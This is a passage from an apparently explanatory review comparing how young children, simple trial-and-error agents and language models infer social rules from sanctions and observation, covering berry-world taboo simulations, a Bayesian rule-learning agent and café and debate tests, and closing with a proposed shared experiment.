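| Models | Gemma 3 4B, with modules up to Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Rules tested | Many, including ones the models found hard | Eight it had already mastered |
| Sanction | Silence, without a reason | A red X on the offender |
| Sign of copying | The habit appears in a message | The habit appears in the stated rule, or success falls |

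A red X at the moment of the violation makes it much easier to tell what the group objects to. The café test could also miss some copying, because a newcomer that paused needlessly after every move could still have reached its goals without breaking the rule. Together, the studies show that some models copy habits along with rules, but not that language models in general cannot tell the two apart. That broader claim would be easier to assess if researchers ran the debates with GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 as the newcomer, or gave the café test to Gemma 4 31B.

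### Agents that start with nothing

Children and language models have both learned a great deal before an experiment begins. Simpler artificial agents can start with no knowledge of rules, so researchers can use them to study what such a learner can learn from sanctions.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world in which groups of eight agents collect berries. The agents learn by trial and error which actions earn points. Most berries are worth four points, but a pink one is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, other berries become worth only one point to that agent. By then the agent has eaten many others, so it has difficulty learning which one was poisonous.

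The researchers compared three worlds. The first had no rules, and the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous pink berries. In the second, eating those berries was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, who could earn points by punishing it. Punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects, and the agents learned to avoid the berries.

In the third world, a harmless berry was taboo as well. For a while in the middle of training, these groups earned more than groups with only the useful rule, even though the agents gave up good food and punished each other over a harmless berry. With two taboos there were more violations, so the agents got more practice at punishing, which works the same way whichever berry the offender has eaten. Once agents punished violations reliably, it became easier for everyone to learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

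Köster and colleagues suggest that this is one reason human societies have so many arbitrary rules. The simulation supports a narrower claim, because the researchers built in much of what a theory of norms has to explain. They decided which berries were taboo and made offenders change colour. They also gave an agent 15 points for punishing an offender and took away 20 for punishing anyone else. The experimenter gives no such reward to a child who corrects Max.

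The agents became good at punishing violations before they stopped committing them. Small children likewise say that people ought to share before they reliably share themselves. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since children have other reasons not to share.

Sanctions do not always teach agents to do the right thing. Li and colleagues also trained simple trial-and-error agents in the café, each for a million steps with a single rule. Without penalties, the agents reached their goals almost every time but usually broke the rule. With penalties for violations and collisions, they spent more than half their time waiting and succeeded in only 8 to 13% of episodes. A learner can tell from a penalty that it has done something wrong, but not what to do instead. Agents in the berry world could eat another berry, whereas a customer in the café may have to find the one permitted door.

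### Learning a rule without any sanctions

A learner can also infer rules by watching people follow them, even if nobody breaks them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built an agent that does this. It shares an environment with three experienced agents who collect apples and keep a river clean, and it assumes that they share some rules but otherwise pursue their own interests. If one of them walks past apples on someone else's land, self-interest is a poor explanation, so the learner judges a rule against taking them more likely.

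The learner starts with 68 possible rules and updates the probability of each one separately, using Bayes' rule as in the corridor example. To judge how well an action fits a rule, it works out what an agent who wanted apples and obeyed the rule would probably do. Nobody in this world punishes anyone, so the learner's only evidence is how others act, which the language models in the café mostly ignored.

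The learner picked up most of the five rules that the other agents followed within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods can take millions. One exception was the rule that farmers must pay the agents who clean the river. Farmers had to run after a cleaner to pay, and often failed. The learner gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4 because it could not distinguish agents who tried to pay and failed from agents who had no duty to pay.

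The learner also accepted far too many rules. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. With five real rules, that is roughly four real rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the agents regularly cleaned the river, so the learner never saw anyone move about while the river was very dirty, and it concluded that this was forbidden.

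This learner is a useful comparison for three-year-olds who infer rules too readily. It reasons carefully, but it starts by assuming that people share rules, and it never sees a sanction that could show which regularities matter. Children who watch a stranger handle some objects are in a similar position. Seeing which actions are sanctioned and which are not would help both the learner and the children discard false rules.

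The comparison with language models is less even. The Bayesian learner had a list of 68 possible rules that included all the true ones, along with accurate information about what the other agents wanted, while GPT-5.6 Sol had to generate the possible rules itself. A closer comparison would give a language model the same list and observations of the same agents.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction can provide both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to follow it. Their own agents didn't need that reason, because they were designed with a built-in motive to comply with any rule they believed existed. Three of these agents started without any rules and came to share some, many of them useless. They had tried the rules out, seen each other follow them and become more confident that they were real.

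### Matching the experiments

The experiments with children and with language models differ in what the learners could see and what the researchers measured:

| Experiment | Evidence available | Response measured | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daxing, ages two and three | An adult names the game, shows how it goes and treats another way as a mistake | Objections to a puppet | The same action when it is not a mistake |
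| A stranger's action, age three | A man handles objects as if he knows them, without any sanctions | Objections to a puppet | The man seems to improvise |
| A group's method, age three | Four adults use one method, then praise or criticise someone who uses another | The child's own choice of method | The group does not react |
| Café, language models | Other customers' behaviour, and sanctions for anyone who breaks the rule | The model's own behaviour and its description of the rule | Telling the model the rule, or adding an unenforced habit |
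| Debate, language models | Other agents' messages, and silence after a violation | The model's own messages | Adding unenforced habits |

Children object when Max breaks the rule, but neither language-model test gives the model a way to object when someone else does. A model can pass both tests by learning what gets it into trouble, without treating the rule as binding on anyone else. The exercise in which Qwen3-VL-4B judged other customers' moves comes closer, but the researchers asked it to judge them.

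In most of the experiments with children, the child never sees anyone receive a sanction, so these experiments cannot show how well children use sanctions to identify a rule. The experiment with the group of adults did vary the sanctions, but it was too small to show much.

### A test for both

One experiment could give children and models the same evidence. Suppose several cartoon characters take turns putting a shell into a bowl. Each one turns the shell over first and taps the bowl afterwards, though neither step has a visible purpose. Sometimes a character forgets to turn the shell over, and the others say "No!" Just as often, a character forgets to tap the bowl, and nobody objects. A second group of learners would see objections only when a character forgets the tap. A third would see the same omissions without any objections.

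The learner would then take a turn, and afterwards watch a new character leave out one of the two steps. Different ways of learning would lead to different results in the first two groups:

| What the learner goes by | On its own turn | When someone omits the enforced step | When someone omits the other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Performs at least the enforced step | Objects | Says nothing |
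| Imitation alone | Performs both steps | Says nothing | Says nothing |
| The assumption that every step is a rule | Performs both steps | Objects | Objects |

The third group would show how readily learners see a rule when there are no sanctions. The two steps swap roles between the first two groups, so a learner who simply finds tapping more interesting could not produce the pattern in the first row.

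Researchers could then penalize the unenforced step, for example by taking away a sticker each time the learner performs it. They would have to measure how often the learner still performs the step, not just how well it does overall. This would avoid the main difficulty with the 200-word limit.

The model should see the same pictures as the child and have the same choices, including speaking up and doing nothing. The instructions should not mention rules, because the child is not told to look for them. The actions should also be new, because a model that recognises a published experiment, as some did with the blicket detector, may know how children usually respond.

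It would be better to start with five-year-olds than three-year-olds, since younger children are often too shy to object. Choosing a sample size is harder for models than for children, because 48 runs of one model are more like testing one child 48 times than testing 48 children. The researchers would need to include several models and vary the actions from run to run.
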